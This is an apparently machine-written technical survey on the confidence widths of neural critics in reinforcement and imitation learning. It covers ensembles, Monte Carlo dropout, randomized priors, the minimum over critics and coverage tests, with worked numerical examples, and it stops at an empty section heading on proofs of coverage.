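# Neural critics with heuristic confidence widths in imitation and reinforcement learning, and whether the widths are reliable

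## Critics, confidence widths and the meaning of coverage

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a learned function, now nearly always a neural network, that predicts how much reward an agent will collect from its current situation. The agent's choices depend on these predictions, so many algorithms give each one a width, which estimates how far off it may be. The width usually comes from the disagreement among several critics trained for the same task (an ensemble), or from the variation in one network's output when random units are switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). The algorithm then adds the width to the prediction to encourage exploration, or subtracts it to encourage caution.

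Both ways of getting a width are heuristics. Disagreement between networks does not measure error, so someone has to prove or check that the true value lies within the width. Checking is hard because the width matters most where the critic has little data.

### What a critic predicts

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes a in s and follows π afterwards. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement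 Learning*, a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, derive from these definitions the recursion on which critics rely, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q^π(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π at s′.

The value is specific to a policy, so if the policy changes, the true value of the same action in the same state generally changes too. In a simulator, one can estimate that value by running the policy many times from that state and action and averaging the returns, but this usually isn't possible in a hospital.

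A critic could learn from complete returns, but those are noisy and reflect the policy that produced them. Most deep reinforcement learning uses a bootstrapped target instead, which contains the critic's own prediction at the next state. The temporal-difference loss is

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ · Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ].

The average runs over stored transitions (s, a, r, s′), with a′ drawn from the current policy. θ stands for the weights in training, and θ⁻ for a lagged copy that the gradient step does not change. The target is everything before the minus sign, and only its r term comes from the environment. Suppose the critic overrates (s′, a′) by 5 and γ is 0.99. Training then pulls Q(s, a) towards a target that is 4.95 too high, even though the loss can be close to zero. A small training loss is therefore weak evidence of a small error. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) conclude in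 *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a width for such a prediction has to include uncertainty about the targets, as well as about whether the network trained on that state. Ordinary regression has no such target uncertainty because its labels are fixed.

In an actor-critic algorithm a second network, the actor, represents the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates highly.

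In imitation learning, the agent gets expert demonstrations instead of the reward it would be given in reinforcement learning. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, is to copy the expert's actions, which needs no critic. Other methods infer a reward or cost from the demonstrations and then run reinforcement learning on it. Viel, Viano and Cevher (2025), in *IL-SOAR*, describe a loop that collects a trajectory, then updates the estimated cost, several critics and the policy, in that order. The cost might come from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, or from an earlier behavioural-cloning run.

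This adds a source of error that the critic's predictions don't reflect, since even a perfect prediction of the inferred cost may be a poor prediction of the true cost. Viel and his coauthors split the learner's shortfall into two terms, one for acting under the inferred cost and one for the gap between the inferred and true costs. The critic's confidence width applies only to the first term.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

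An action that gives a reward of 0 or 14 with equal probability has a value of 7, but no amount of experience makes the next reward predictable. This randomness in the outcomes is called aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that has tried the action twice and received 14 both times may well estimate its value as 14. That mistake comes from a lack of data, and the uncertainty behind it is called epistemic.

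A confidence width should normally describe uncertainty about the value, not the spread of individual returns. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) explain in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* that an agent exploring with a bonus for the spread of returns would keep choosing the noisiest action forever, because that spread never shrinks. Uncertainty about the value, called epistemic uncertainty, does shrink on average as data accumulate, and ensemble disagreement is meant to estimate it. *BCPPO* (2026), which presents a safe reinforcement learning method with several critics that predict future cost, describes their disagreement as sensitivity to training data and optimisation, which neither captures randomness in outcomes nor proves an action unsafe.

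More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although the term is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two inputs. All the training examples come from input 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Examples from input 0 carry no information about that bit, so the uncertainty at input 1 stays at exactly one bit however large the dataset grows. All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the field's standard measure, and a single label from input 1 would remove it. Similarly, if the old policy never took an action, another million transitions from that policy may leave a critic as uncertain about the action's value as before.

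Researchers disagree more widely about the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the division too simplistic for machine learning. *Position* (2025) points to conflicting definitions. If only two models remain possible and they flatly contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is large when defined by disagreement between models but close to zero when defined by how many models remain. A test of a critic's width can mostly avoid this dispute, because it checks whether the true value lies inside the interval, regardless of how the uncertainty is classified.

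### The interval and a case where it misses

Write w(s, a) for the width and β for the width multiplier, the factor that scales it. The interval is Q(s, a) ± β·w(s, a), and its coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside:

coverage = P( |Q^π(s, a) − Q(s, a)| ≤ β·w(s, a) ), with (s, a) drawn from some distribution D.

Coverage depends on D, which is easy to forget. The same critic with the same β could cover 95% of the pairs in its training data and 20% of those that a new policy visits, so a coverage figure means little unless we know which pairs it was measured on.

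If the errors were Gaussian around zero and w were their true standard deviation, multipliers of 1, 2 and 3 would cover about 68%, 95% and 99.7% of cases. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) uses those figures as targets in regression. An ensemble's errors may not be Gaussian, though. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees at least 95% coverage for a distribution of any shape, but with a multiplier of 1/√0.05, about 4.5. The upper bound in Oren and colleagues' theorem uses the same formula, 1/√δ for a failure probability of δ. This guarantee still requires that the predictions are right on average and that w is the standard deviation of the actual error.

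Now suppose five critics rate the same action at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and its true value is 7. The mean is 10. The squared deviations from it are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.4, so the standard deviation is 0.63. The two-standard-deviation interval runs from 8.7 to 11.3 and misses. With the Chebyshev multiplier it runs from 7.2 to 12.8 and still misses. (Dividing by four instead of five, as statisticians do for small samples, gives 0.71. The two-standard-deviation interval then still misses, while the Chebyshev one, from 6.8 to 13.2, only just takes in the 7.)

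Adding more critics of the same kind wouldn't help. A hundred critics scattered around 10 would only estimate the 10 more precisely. Their spread measures how far they are from one another, so it misses the three-point error that they have in common. More generally, *CARE-VI* (2026) notes that disagreement between two critics measures differential error and cannot represent a fluctuation that both share. Critics trained on the same data and similar targets could easily share such a fluctuation.

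### Ranking, coverage and sharpness

The width in this example may still be useful for ranking errors. Suppose the same critics rate a second action at 17, 20, 20, 20 and 23, and its true value is 11. The standard deviation for this action is 1.9 and the error is 9. The action with the larger width also has the larger error, so the widths rank the two errors correctly, although at β = 2 they cover neither error.

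Ranking means that larger widths go with larger errors. Researchers usually measure it with Spearman's correlation, which depends only on order, or Pearson's, which measures a linear relation. A related test is whether the widths can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a larger width than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

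Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, ran tests of this kind on a critic. They took a partly trained policy for a simulated task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and trained the critic on the policy's data. They labelled a fixed set of states as familiar or unfamiliar according to how densely the policy visits them, then compared two training losses by the AUROC and by the Pearson correlation between width and value error. They call the better scores better calibration, which is a loose use of the word, since multiplying every width by ten would leave both scores unchanged.

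Researchers who test uncertainty in chemistry and materials science have been more careful here. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses Spearman's correlation because it ignores scale, and adds a separate measure for scale. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) notes that widths exactly proportional to the errors would rank them perfectly but might still fail a calibration test. In the example of the two actions above, each error is 4.74 times its width, so β = 5 would cover both, but finding that β requires the true values or a proxy for them.

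Coverage at a stated level tests whether confidence widths have the right scale. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) uses it as the main criterion: intervals with a nominal level of 90% should contain the answer in 90% of the test cases. Coverage of 99% also misses the target, though for a cautious agent this error is preferable to coverage below 90%. Coverage is an average, so intervals that always contain the answer on easy states but only 80% of the time on hard ones can still have 90% coverage overall.

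An interval can also achieve high coverage simply by being very wide, so sharpness matters too. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000, a width of 1,000 everywhere always covers the return but gives the agent no information. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) makes the same point with a forecast that is always the overall distribution of outcomes, whatever the input, which is calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) gives an example closer to a critic's width, in which a constant equal to the model's average error does well on calibration measures but carries no information about which predictions to distrust.

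Comparing the sharpness of intervals is useful only when they already have the right coverage. In *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026), a random forest was the sharpest of three models of magnetic materials, but its intervals were poorly calibrated.

### The shifts a critic meets

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a critic and the cases on which the agent uses it. It takes at least three forms, which affect the reliability of a confidence width in different ways.

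When a critic learns from a fixed dataset, every state in the temporal-difference loss comes from that dataset, but a′ in the target comes from the current policy, which may favour actions missing from the data. As Levine and colleagues explain in their tutorial, training the policy makes this worse. If the critic overrates an untried action, the policy learns to take it, and the inflated value enters the next round of targets. An agent that can act in the world will discover the error by trying the action, but an offline learner cannot. The tutorial reproduces a run on a simulated running robot in which the return rises and then falls sharply as training continues, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall.

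This selection also undermines coverage. Intervals that contain the true value for 95% of randomly chosen actions may miss it for most of the actions the policy picks, because the policy selects the actions with the largest predictions, and many of those predictions are overestimates.

A changed policy also reaches different states. Levine and colleagues use a result about behavioural cloning to illustrate how quickly the resulting errors can grow. A policy that errs at rate ε on its training states can make on the order of H²ε mistakes over H steps, compared with Hε if it is trained on states it visits itself. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 10 mistakes compared with 0.1.

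Finally, the environment may change, as when a robot carries a heavier load or moves from a simulator to real hardware. Predictions can then be wrong even for state-action pairs with plenty of data. Critics that agreed before the change will still agree if nothing in their inputs reveals it. *UACER* (2025), a method for robust adversarial reinforcement learning, uses an ensemble in such non-stationary environments. It defines the combined value by treating the critics as independent, unbiased estimates of the true value, but a change in the environment may bias them.

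### Which side of the interval has to hold

Optimistic and cautious agents rely on opposite ends of the interval. An exploring agent picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, Q + βw, and ignores the lower bound. If the upper bound is at or above the true value everywhere, the agent either eventually tries a good action or keeps choosing actions with even higher bounds. Each disappointing attempt then supplies data that should lower that action's bound. Oren and colleagues explicitly require the bound to tighten with more samples. If the upper bound is too low on the best action, the agent may never try it and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

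A cautious agent picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, Q − βw. If the bound never exceeds the true value, the chosen action is worth at least its bound, and no other action has a higher guaranteed value. If the bound is too high on one bad action in a thousand, the agent is quite likely to choose that action. For this reason, Levine and colleagues regard caution as much more demanding than exploration. Exploration needs only a set of possibilities that includes good behaviour, even if it also includes a lot of bad behaviour, whereas caution needs the width to reflect how far the critic can be trusted. Making every width larger has a drawback, because overly conservative estimates impede learning.

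The five critics' upper bound of 11.3 is above the true value of 7, so an exploring agent tries the action, receives about 7 and learns from the result. Their lower bound of 8.7 is also above 7, so a cautious agent will reject a safe alternative worth 8 and take the action worth 7. A common substitute for this lower bound is the lowest of the five predictions, which is 9 and leads to the same bad choice.

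When critics predict costs instead of rewards, the low end of their range becomes the optimistic one, which is easy to get wrong in imitation learning. For Viel and colleagues, optimism means underestimating the cost, and one of their two rules takes the minimum over the critics. If the critics predicted costs of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 and the true cost were 7, that rule would return 9. It would still overestimate the action's cost, and the agent might never try the action.

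## How ensembles, dropout and related methods produce a width

The examples so far assumed five critics that disagree. Networks with the same architecture, starting weights and training data would make much the same predictions, so a method has to vary something to make them differ. That choice largely determines which errors the width can detect.

### Ensembles

For N critics Q₁ to Q_N, the usual prediction and width are the mean and the standard deviation:

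Q̄(s, a) = (1/N) Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

w(s, a) = √[ (1/N) Σ ( Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a) )² ].

Some implementations divide by N − 1 instead of N. This makes the width 5% larger with ten critics and 41% larger with two, so a multiplier tuned for one formula doesn't carry over to the other.

The simplest way to make critics differ is to give each one different random initial weights. Training brings their predictions together on the state-action pairs in the data, but the networks extrapolate differently elsewhere. In *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022) use only this source of variation. Their critics all learn the same target, so the predictions converge on pairs that training has sampled often, and the paper treats the remaining disagreement as a sign of novelty.

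The second source is the data. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) gives one network K output heads, each of which predicts the value of every available action. A random mask includes each data point in each head's training set with probability p.

Masks let the width reflect the luck of the sample, which different initial weights can't do. Suppose an agent has tried the coin-flip action from the last section four times and received 0, 14, 14 and 14. The action's true value is 7. Critics that all train on these data and fit them closely predict 10.5, so the width is near zero. With masks, one head might keep the 0 and one of the 14s and predict 7, while another keeps two 14s and predicts 14.

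Many implementations drop the masks. Bootstrapped DQN worked even at p = 1, where every head trains on all the data and, as *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) points out, the heads differ only in their initialisation. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) also uses p = 1 to save computation, though each of its heads has its own target network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried masks in *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* and found no gain. All of this evidence is about how well the agents performed, so it doesn't show that the widths were equally accurate with and without masks.

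Training each critic in an ensemble on a separate part of the dataset doesn't guarantee diversity. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an ensemble trained this way whose critics differed very little. Their spread therefore underestimated the uncertainty, which left the agent more prone to take actions outside the data.

Some methods therefore deliberately make the critics differ. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trains a controller for electricity networks and subtracts a diversity term from the critics' loss. The term is the average squared difference between pairs of critics, which equals twice their variance (with N − 1 in the denominator). Training thus lowers the loss by increasing the width on state-action pairs in the data. The coefficient on this term partly determines the width, regardless of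 the critics' errors. *RewardUQ* (2026), which studies reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), uses a gentler method, penalising each ensemble member for moving far from its random starting weights.

An ensemble of N separate critics needs about N times the memory and computation of one, although a graphics processor can run them in parallel. Heads on a shared network need less of both. In *RewardUQ* the ensemble consists of small heads on a single pretrained language model, so the members share everything below the heads.

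### Fixed random networks

Early in training, ordinary ensembles have a problem that Mai, Mani and Paull (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe. Freshly initialised networks all predict small values, so the width is small just when the critics have had the least data. Randomized priors are a remedy. Each critic becomes the sum of a trained network fₖ and a random network pₖ that never changes:

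Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + λ · pₖ(s, a).

Training fits the sum to the target. Where data are plentiful, fₖ learns to cancel its own prior and the critics' predictions agree, but where there are no data, the priors remain in the predictions. Suppose two critics have prior terms of +3 and −3 at an untried action, and both trained parts give 10. The predictions are then 13 and 7, and the width is 3. Doubling λ would double the width to 6. The designer's choice of λ therefore largely determines the width far from the data, whatever the critic's actual error is.

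*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes combining these priors with resampled ensembles, based on an analysis of linear models and deliberately simple experiments. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) tested ensembles of 1 to 100 networks and found that adding priors was crucial for joint predictions, which concern several inputs at once. However, it drew its priors from the same process that generated the data, an advantage that is unavailable when training a critic. Mai and colleagues note that the priors also add a large initial bias to every value, which can destabilise exploration unless the agent accounts for its uncertainty when exploring.

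Epistemic neural networks generalise the ensemble. The network takes a random index z as an extra input, so one set of weights gives many predictions Q(s, a, z), and the width is their standard deviation over z. If z is the index of an ensemble member, this is an ordinary ensemble. The epinet, a version that needs less compute, leaves a large base network unchanged and adds a small network that takes z and the base network's features as inputs.

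Random network distillation, which dates from 2018, also uses a fixed random network, but needs no ensemble. A second network f is trained to reproduce the random network g on the states that the agent visits, and the width is the remaining error:

w(s) = ‖ f(s) − g(s) ‖².

The error is small on familiar states and usually larger on new ones. The method needs only two extra networks, one of which is never trained. But neither network predicts reward, so this width isn't in units of return. If all rewards were ten times larger, the critic's errors would grow about tenfold and w would stay the same. The width also leaves out any uncertainty further along the trajectory, which *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) tries to include.

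### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability p, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and runs the same state and action through the network T times. The T predictions replace those of the N critics in the formulas above. *When to ASK* (2026), in which a reinforcement-learning agent gets help from a language model when uncertain, uses this method because it is an implicit ensemble with no extra parameters.

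The scale of the resulting width depends heavily on p. Take a critic whose final output is Σ vᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ are the hidden units and vᵢ their weights, with dropout on those units only. Implementations normally divide the surviving units by 1 − p to keep the average output unchanged. The variance of the prediction is then

w² = [ p / (1 − p) ] · Σ (vᵢhᵢ)².

Raising the dropout rate p from 0.1 to 0.2 with the weights fixed makes the width 1.5 times as large. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the width only through the weights and the hidden units. More passes measure the same spread more precisely but don't change its scale.

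Dropout's repeated passes also take time. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares an ensemble of ten critics with dropout at p = 0.1, using 500 passes through each of two critics. The ensemble took 2.6 hours and scored 0.832, while dropout took 20.3 hours and scored 0.600, although both agents eventually learned an expert policy. The paper attributes dropout's weaker performance partly to noisier widths and overconfidence on unseen data. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the width, because ten critics may also give a better average prediction than two.

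Zhang combines ensembles with dropout. In his first test, the controller has five critics and runs each under four dropout masks at p = 0.05, so every width comes from 20 predictions. The argument for combining them is that dropout only varies the network around one solution, while separately trained critics can reach different ones. In the second, larger test, he uses six critics and p = 0.08, which he chose by grid search and describes as a favourable trade-off between reward, stability and constraint costs. The dropout rate was therefore tuned for the agent's performance, even though it also scales the width.

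### Why the spread of a distributional critic is not a width

A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns, often as a set of quantiles, instead of only the average. The spread of that distribution can be used as a width, although it measures how much returns vary rather than how uncertain the critic is about its prediction.

The coin-flip action shows why this is a mistake. A perfect distributional critic predicts returns of 0 and 14 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 7. Its estimate of the action's value, also 7, is exact, so the width should be zero. Kanazawa and colleagues make the same point more cautiously, saying that the spread is mainly aleatoric after training but can include epistemic uncertainty as well early on.

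A variance network has a similar problem. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and learns both by minimising the average of (μ − y)²/σ² + ln σ² over the training targets y. Mai and colleagues explain that σ² then captures any noise in the targets, including changes caused by policy updates.

To get an epistemic width from distributional critics, one has to train several and compare them. Kanazawa and colleagues use their disagreement in this way. Zhang gives explicit formulas. Let P₁ to P_B be the predicted return distributions, and let P̄ be the distribution whose quantiles are the averages of theirs. Then

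epistemic = (1/B) Σ W₂²(P_b, P̄)

aleatoric = (1/B) Σ Var(P_b),

where W₂² is the average squared difference between the quantiles of two distributions.

This epistemic term is still not quite a width for the value, because it can be large even when the critics predict the same value. Suppose one critic predicts a return of exactly 7 and another predicts 0 or 14 with equal probability. Both have an expected return of 7. But the average quantiles are 3.5 and 10.5, so every quantile of either critic is 3.5 away from P̄, and the epistemic term is 3.5² = 12.25. The critics differ only in the risk they predict. A wide interval may be useful here, but it isn't evidence that the predicted value is wrong.

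Cautious value estimates can also mix up the two kinds of spread. Li and colleagues describe Truncated Quantile Critics, a method that pools the quantiles of several distributional critics and drops the highest ones. For the coin-flip action, dropping them lowers the estimate below 7 even if every critic is perfect.

### The minimum of several critics

Many algorithms never compute a width. TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, two standard methods for continuous actions, train two critics and use the lower prediction, which is equivalent to a lower confidence bound with a fixed multiplier on the width.

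Suppose Q₁ is the larger of the two predictions. Their mean minus half their gap is

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − (Q₁ − Q₂)/2 = Q₂,

which is the minimum. Each prediction lies exactly half the gap from the mean, so half the gap is also their standard deviation when one divides by N. The minimum is therefore Q̄ − w, with β = 1. Changing the sign gives the maximum, Q̄ + w. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) give this derivation in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*.

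With more than two critics the minimum no longer equals the mean minus a fixed multiple of their observed spread, but it does on average if the predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian. Write each prediction as Qᵢ = μ + σZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard Gaussian variable. The lowest prediction is then μ + σ · min(Zᵢ), so

E[ min Qᵢ ] = μ − c(N) · σ, with c(N) = E[ max(Z₁, …, Z_N) ].

The largest of N standard Gaussian draws tends to grow with N, and so does c(N). For N = 2, half the average gap between the two draws gives c(2) = 1/√π, or about 0.56. The other values require numerical integration.

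| Number of critics N | c(N) | Expected minimum if μ = 20 and σ = 2 | Chance that a bound at μ − c(N)σ holds, in the ideal case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 18.9 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17.7 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 | 94% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 15.5 | 99% |

The last column supposes that the error of μ is itself Gaussian around zero with standard deviation σ, which nothing in the construction guarantees.

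When the value estimate is the minimum over critics, the number of critics sets the width multiplier. Going from 2 critics to 50 for a more stable estimate also quadruples that multiplier, which makes the agent more cautious. With an explicit Q̄ − βw, extra critics would mostly make the estimate steadier. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) uses this effect of the minimum by extending Soft Actor-Critic from 2 critics to N (SAC-N). It notes that the minimum acts like a penalty on the standard deviation, with a coefficient that depends on N.

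The multipliers of 1 and 0.56 for two critics are consistent because they apply to different quantities. The 1 multiplies half the observed gap, and the 0.56 multiplies the σ of the distribution from which the critics came. Half the gap between two draws averages only 0.56σ, so two critics greatly underestimate even the spread of that distribution.

Real critics aren't independent. If their predictions have a correlation of ρ, the expected minimum is only c(N)·σ·√(1 − ρ) below the mean, which halves the penalty at ρ = 0.75. Li and colleagues point out that taking the minimum is also wasteful, because it ignores every critic except the lowest. REDQ instead takes the minimum over a random subset of the ensemble. By the same formula, the multiplier then depends on the size of the subset, so adding critics to the ensemble doesn't increase the penalty.

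### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Ciosek and colleagues identify two problems with how Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 explore. The first, which they call pessimistic underexploration, comes from using a lower bound. If the bound has a false peak, the policy narrows around it and stops trying the actions that would reveal the error. The second is that a Gaussian policy samples equally on both sides of its mean, although earlier policies have probably already explored one side.

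Optimistic Actor-Critic, their alternative, keeps the two critics and adds a second policy that only collects data. At each step it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the two critics, Q̄, and half their gap, w.
2. Form the upper bound Q̄ + β_UB · w.
3. Find the gradient g of this bound with respect to the action, at the mean action μ_T of the ordinary policy.
4. Shift the mean in the direction of the gradient and leave the covariance Σ as it was: μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) · Σg / √(gᵀΣg).
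5. Draw an action from the shifted policy and store the resulting transition.
6. Train both critics towards r + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂) at the next state, and train the ordinary policy on a lower bound Q̄ + β_LB · w, where β_LB is negative.

The constant δ limits the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their distributions differ. Without this limit, the exploring agent might choose actions where the linear approximation in steps 3 and 4 is poor, or take a catastrophic action that ends the episode.

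This algorithm multiplies the same width, w, by three different numbers. The critics' target uses −1, because it takes the minimum of the two predictions. In the main experiments, the policy uses −3.65 and exploration uses +4.66. If the critics predict 10 and 12, the mean is 11 and w is 1, so the action's value is 10 in the target, 7.35 for the ordinary policy and 15.66 for exploration. None of these multipliers was chosen by checking coverage. Ciosek and colleagues chose the last two by searching for the highest average performance over the first 250,000 steps on four simulated robots. With four training steps per environment step, the same kind of search gave −2.54 and +4.36.

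This exploration rule does not need the upper bound to be valid. The formula in step 4 divides by the size of the gradient, so the mean always moves by the same distance, √(2δ), measured in the policy's own standard deviations, and the width affects only the direction. Adding 1,000 to every width would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, because the gradient would stay the same. A good return from this rule is therefore weak evidence about coverage.

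On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, Optimistic Actor-Critic reached a return of 5,033 ± 147 and Soft Actor-Critic 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals), both with four training steps per environment step. Ciosek and colleagues had not used this task for tuning. To test whether the width mattered, they also ran a version that shifts the policy by the gradient of the lower bound instead of the upper bound. The upper bound did better on the humanoid but made little or no difference on the other tasks. They acknowledge that their two critics share the same target, and present half the gap between them as an easily computed estimate that a better one could replace.

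*Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) argues that the KL limit keeps exploration too close to a conservatively trained policy. It removes the limit and corrects the bias that the separate exploration policy introduces into the conservative policy's training.

### Other ways to choose exploratory actions

When there are only a few discrete actions, the agent can compute Q̄ + βw for each one and take the highest without using a gradient, as in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*. Kanazawa and colleagues instead choose the action on which their critics disagree most, regardless of its predicted value.

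Bootstrapped DQN explores without calculating a width. It picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows that head's preferred actions until the end. Two variants tested in the same paper, one that chose a new head at every step and one that took a majority vote, did not explore effectively, although their networks had the same architecture. An agent that has to take many unusual actions in a row is unlikely to succeed if it changes its plan at every step. How an algorithm uses its critics' disagreement can therefore matter as much as the disagreement itself.

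Zhang adds his epistemic term to the predicted return, but the two have different units because the term is a squared distance. Measuring costs in cents instead of dollars would multiply the prediction by 100 and the term by 10,000. He therefore adjusts the term's coefficient during training so that the average bonus, which is the coefficient times the term, matches a chosen fraction of the predicted return. That fraction falls over time. If the distances between the critics' predictions all halved, the term would fall to a quarter of its size and the coefficient would roughly quadruple. The schedule for the fraction therefore controls how optimistic the agent is overall, and the width only determines which actions get more of the bonus.

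### Widths in the training target and the policy's objective

In the algorithm of Li and colleagues, the width enters the target from which the critics learn. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, the target is

y = r + γ · [ Q̄(s′, a′) − β · w(s′, a′) ],

with N − 1 in the formula for w.

Unlike the multiplier of an interval, this β has an effect that accumulates, because the target at each state already includes penalties from later states. Suppose the penalty βw is the same everywhere and the episode never ends. The critic's total penalty D then satisfies D = γ(D + βw), so D = γβw/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, this is 99 times βw. The five critics from the last section had a width of 0.63, so β = 1 would eventually lower their predictions by about 62 points. In practice the width varies and most episodes end, but a modest β in the target can still make the critic's predictions much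 lower.

Li and colleagues show that the right β would equal the critics' average error divided by their standard deviation. Because that ratio differs between state-action pairs, no constant is right everywhere. They therefore make β an input to the networks and train on a range of values at once. The agent explores with small values of β. They then evaluate the resulting policies and keep the one with the best return, so they don't have to choose β in advance, but the final choice still depends only on performance.

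A method can also apply the width only in the policy's objective and not in the target, as Optimistic Actor-Critic does with its coefficient of −3.65. The policy then avoids actions on which the critics disagree, and the penalty doesn't accumulate over time. *UACER* also applies the width when it combines its critics to train the policy, but its coefficient changes on a schedule, so the combination allows optimistic estimates early in training and becomes conservative later.

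Taking the minimum for each action separately can be more cautious than any of the critics. Suppose one critic rates two actions at 8 and 12, and another rates them at 12 and 8. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability is worth 10 according to both critics, but only 8 if the minimum is taken for each action. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises SAC-N so that it can account for this. It treats the values of all actions in a state as one vector, builds a set of plausible vectors from the ensemble, and optimises the policy against that set.

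### Widths as weights on training samples

A width can also decide how much each target counts. In their method, inverse-variance reinforcement learning, Mai and colleagues replace the plain average in the temporal-difference loss with a weighted one:

L = Σ ωₖ · ( Q(sₖ, aₖ) − yₖ )² / Σ ωₖ, with ωₖ = 1 / ( γ²σₖ² + ξ ).

Here σₖ² is the variance of the prediction at the next state, and ξ is a constant that stops a few confident targets from dominating. Suppose the variance terms γ²σₖ² for a batch of four targets are 1, 100, 100 and 100. If ξ is 0, the effective batch size, (Σωₖ)² / Σωₖ², is 1.06, so the three high-variance targets have almost no effect on training. If ξ is 100, the effective batch size rises to 3.6. Mai and colleagues' method can set ξ automatically for each batch so that the effective size never falls below a chosen minimum.

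Part of the target's variance also comes from randomness in the reward, the next state and the policy's next action. A variance network estimates this part, and its loss is added to the loss above. The variance at the next state comes from an ensemble of variance networks, with the members' means and variances merged into one estimate.

Widths used for weighting need the right relative sizes but, unlike intervals, not the right scale, because multiplying all the variances and ξ by ten leaves the loss unchanged. Mai and colleagues recognise that scale does matter for an exploration bonus, which is added to the prediction. For the bonus they switch to the standard deviation of an ordinary ensemble because it is usually on the same scale as the prediction. This is a much weaker justification than showing that the standard deviation covers the prediction's error.

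SUNRISE, an older heuristic, weights each target by 0.5 plus a sigmoid of −T·w, where w is the width and T is a constant. The weight stays between 0.5 and 1, so even the most uncertain target counts at least half as much as a certain one. For offline learning, UWAC uses inverse-variance weights from Monte Carlo dropout to reduce the influence of unfamiliar actions. Weighting makes a bad target matter less but doesn't correct it, and if all the critics agree on an inflated value, that value gets full weight.

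### Widths as thresholds

Several recent systems use the width as a switch. *Dual-Gated Epistemic Time-Dilation* (2026) lets an agent skip computation only when its policy's entropy and the gap between two value critics are both below set limits. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) examines DRIL, an imitation-learning method that uses an ensemble of behavioural-cloning policies with different initial weights and resampled data. DRIL gives the learner a negative reward when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a high quantile of its disagreement on the expert's data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead shrinks rewards gradually as the width grows.

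Zhang's controller switches to a conventional optimiser when its epistemic term exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a low quantile of that term over held-out states where the learned policy does much worse than a reference policy. At the 10% quantile, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in the critical states. At the 20% quantile, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. The term had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the reward the policy lost per episode, while four standard novelty detectors had slightly negative correlations.

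These results are useful, but they concern the policy's shortfall, not the critic's error. Zhang also had to set the threshold separately for each trained model, because the raw size of the epistemic term wasn't comparable between ensembles that differed only in their training run.

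## Proofs that a width covers the error, and their conditions

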